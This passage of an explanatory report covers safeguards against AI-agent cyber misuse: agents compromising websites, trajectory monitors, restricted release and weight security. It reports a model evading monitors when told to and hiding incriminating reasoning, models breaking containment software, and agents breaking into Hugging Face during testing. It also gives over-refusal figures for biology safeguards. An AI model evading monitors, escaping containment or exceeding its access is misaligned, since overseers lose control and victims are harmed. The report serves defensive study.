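According to AI CERTs, some researchers urged caution about the report because outsiders had confirmed little of it. Their caution is reasonable, since Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which only Anthropic can see.

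Later evidence supports the general claim better than the exact percentage. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge reported on a hacker whose agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială*, relaying a Reuters report, says the agents compromised more than 100. Each of the hacker's instructions was under 100 Chinese characters. Reuters identified victims independently, and several companies confirmed incidents, though it isn't clear how much data the hacker took.

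### Why a single bypass is worth more

A person who gets advice from a model needs time to understand it and act on it. In the earlier example, a novice who needs 60 answers and can use three a day takes 20 days to finish the project, even without safeguards. An agent can act on each answer immediately. If it gets through 600 steps a day, the same work takes about two and a half hours, and nearly all the remaining delay comes from bypassing the filter.

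Developers therefore have less time to repair a filter. Fagerland found that a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to repair Claude Fable 5's filter in June 2026. In 18 days, one agent could complete 18 break-ins of that length in a row, and an attacker can run many agents at once. At Fagerland's estimate of about $50 in AI costs per compromised site, money would be little obstacle.

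The attacker also needs less skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk from the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

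GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score because its software let Claude link hacking techniques into a whole operation. Dozens of medium-risk users used at least as wide a range of known techniques. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone individuals.

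These are Anthropic's assessments of accounts it caught, so they may not represent attackers in general. Using an agent also doesn't guarantee success, since roughly nine in ten of the websites in Fagerland's case had not been broken into when he reported it. But each attempt costs so little that an attacker can keep trying after many failures.

### Judging a series of actions

Testing a password, searching a network and copying a database are routine tasks for a company's technical staff, but the same steps may amount to theft when someone combines them on another organization's network. A filter that judges each action separately can miss the theft. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps across several sessions or accounts.

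A developer could make the filter stricter about single actions, but agents take so many actions that false alarms would add up. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of actions, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for whole exchanges. If a programmer's agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and the errors are independent, about 39% of harmless sessions would have at least one false alarm.

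A monitor can instead judge the whole trajectory, the running record of what a model has reasoned and done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can also pause the session. The company built it after one of its own models, in internal use, got around restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself and used failures it already knew about.

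OpenAI has since added a similar monitor to Astra for customers. It is designed to catch a model that departs from its user's wishes, so some products let the user review and resume a paused task. This review does not stop a user who wants an attack to succeed.

To guard against misuse, OpenAI relies on a separate set of classifiers that can block the model's output without the user's consent. In higher-risk uses, one of them reads Astra's internal activations and holds back the output while another system checks it. Holding output back matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's actions can do harm without anyone reading and applying them first. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, and has Astra refuse these accounts most security work that could serve either attack or defence.

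Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 by improving its cyber classifiers and developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is also working on signals for multi-step actions that a model takes without human direction. Anthropic still blocks individual requests that are plainly forbidden, such as ransomware development, on its most capable models.

A trajectory monitor can only check the part of an operation it has access to. OpenAI can't link certain requests from customers' own programs into a single trajectory. An attacker can also divide the work among models from different companies. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an attack system connected to several leading hosted models and to models on local machines. No single developer would have seen everything the system did, and the local models had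 no output filter unless the attacker added one.

The model's written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. A malicious user might give the same instruction. Monitors that also have access to a model's actions should be more reliable. In tests of a related model, GPT-6 Sol, they detected sabotage much more often than monitors given only its reasoning.

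For now, speed makes some agents easier to detect. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second, far more than a person could. Google's analysts say current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them, but the analysts expect later tools to be stealthier.

### Holding back the strongest cyber abilities

Because it's hard to tell an attack from a legitimate test, developers also limit who can use their models' strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic gave its Mythos models to selected partners first, partly to study what the models could do before a wider release. OpenAI released Astra to the public with strict cyber filters and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also restricts its most cyber-capable configurations.

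In OpenAI's own tests, these restrictions greatly reduced how often Astra completed cyber tasks. With the standard filters, it completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited. With the looser settings of Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI planned to let Blue members use Astra for advanced cyber work after the first group of testers.

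Anthropic's September report offers some evidence that restriction works. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, while attackers misused its less capable models. But the public had access to Fable for only about nine weeks of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

Restricted release works only if approved users keep control of their accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent designed to run on other people's models and carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its operators avoid the cost of running a model, and any ban falls on the victim's account. Identity checks at sign-up can't prevent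 this, so developers also have to detect when someone else takes over an approved account.

### Could a model help steal its own weights?

The weight-security measures described earlier are meant to stop theft by a person, or by a program that a person controls. Developers now let AI agents write code and run experiments on their own networks. An agent that acted against its instructions could be an insider threat that staff vetting was not designed to catch.

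OpenAI tested Astra on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain programs and control their connections. Astra solved 10 of them, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. It broke through one of the three programs that control outgoing data. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone because other barriers surround it. Even so, the result is a reason to enforce a limit on outgoing data in separate hardware, where a model can't remove it by breaking the software on its own machine.

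The limit itself works the same way against a model as against a person, because the file is just as large whoever tries to copy it. Two-party authorisation still helps, provided the second party is human. Code review needs more care because Anthropic uses Claude to help check routine changes, and if Claude also writes them, one fault in the model could affect both the change and the check. The sealed networks that Thiergart and colleagues propose against hostile states would also make it harder for a model to send its weights out.

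When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, it strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, isolated its tests and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules.

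OpenAI had already seen models act outside their limits. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. A misuse filter is designed to detect users seeking forbidden help, but no user had intended this break-in. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, but developers often test models with those safeguards off. Preventing such incidents therefore also depends on how the model behaves and how well the developer contains it.

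### What carries over

Controls that keep human thieves from the weights are as useful for an agent as for a chatbot. Filters can still detect a plainly forbidden request, whether the user wants an explanation or wants the model to do the work. Refusal training has also improved. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests without any filter, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had developed these prompts against older models, so the gap overstates how much harder a new attack would be.

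The older reasoning applies best to biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. OpenAI continues to assume that someone planning a biological attack would need repeated, tailored help.

SecureBio tested the biology safeguards and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which is a considerable burden for biologists.

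Automated laboratories could weaken this protection by letting a model carry out some of the physical work. Laboratory automation is one of the bottlenecks OpenAI wants to monitor as it prepares for models that could help experts create new pathogens. Companies that run automated laboratories would need to check the experiments they accept, because a filter on one model can't stop an order from another.
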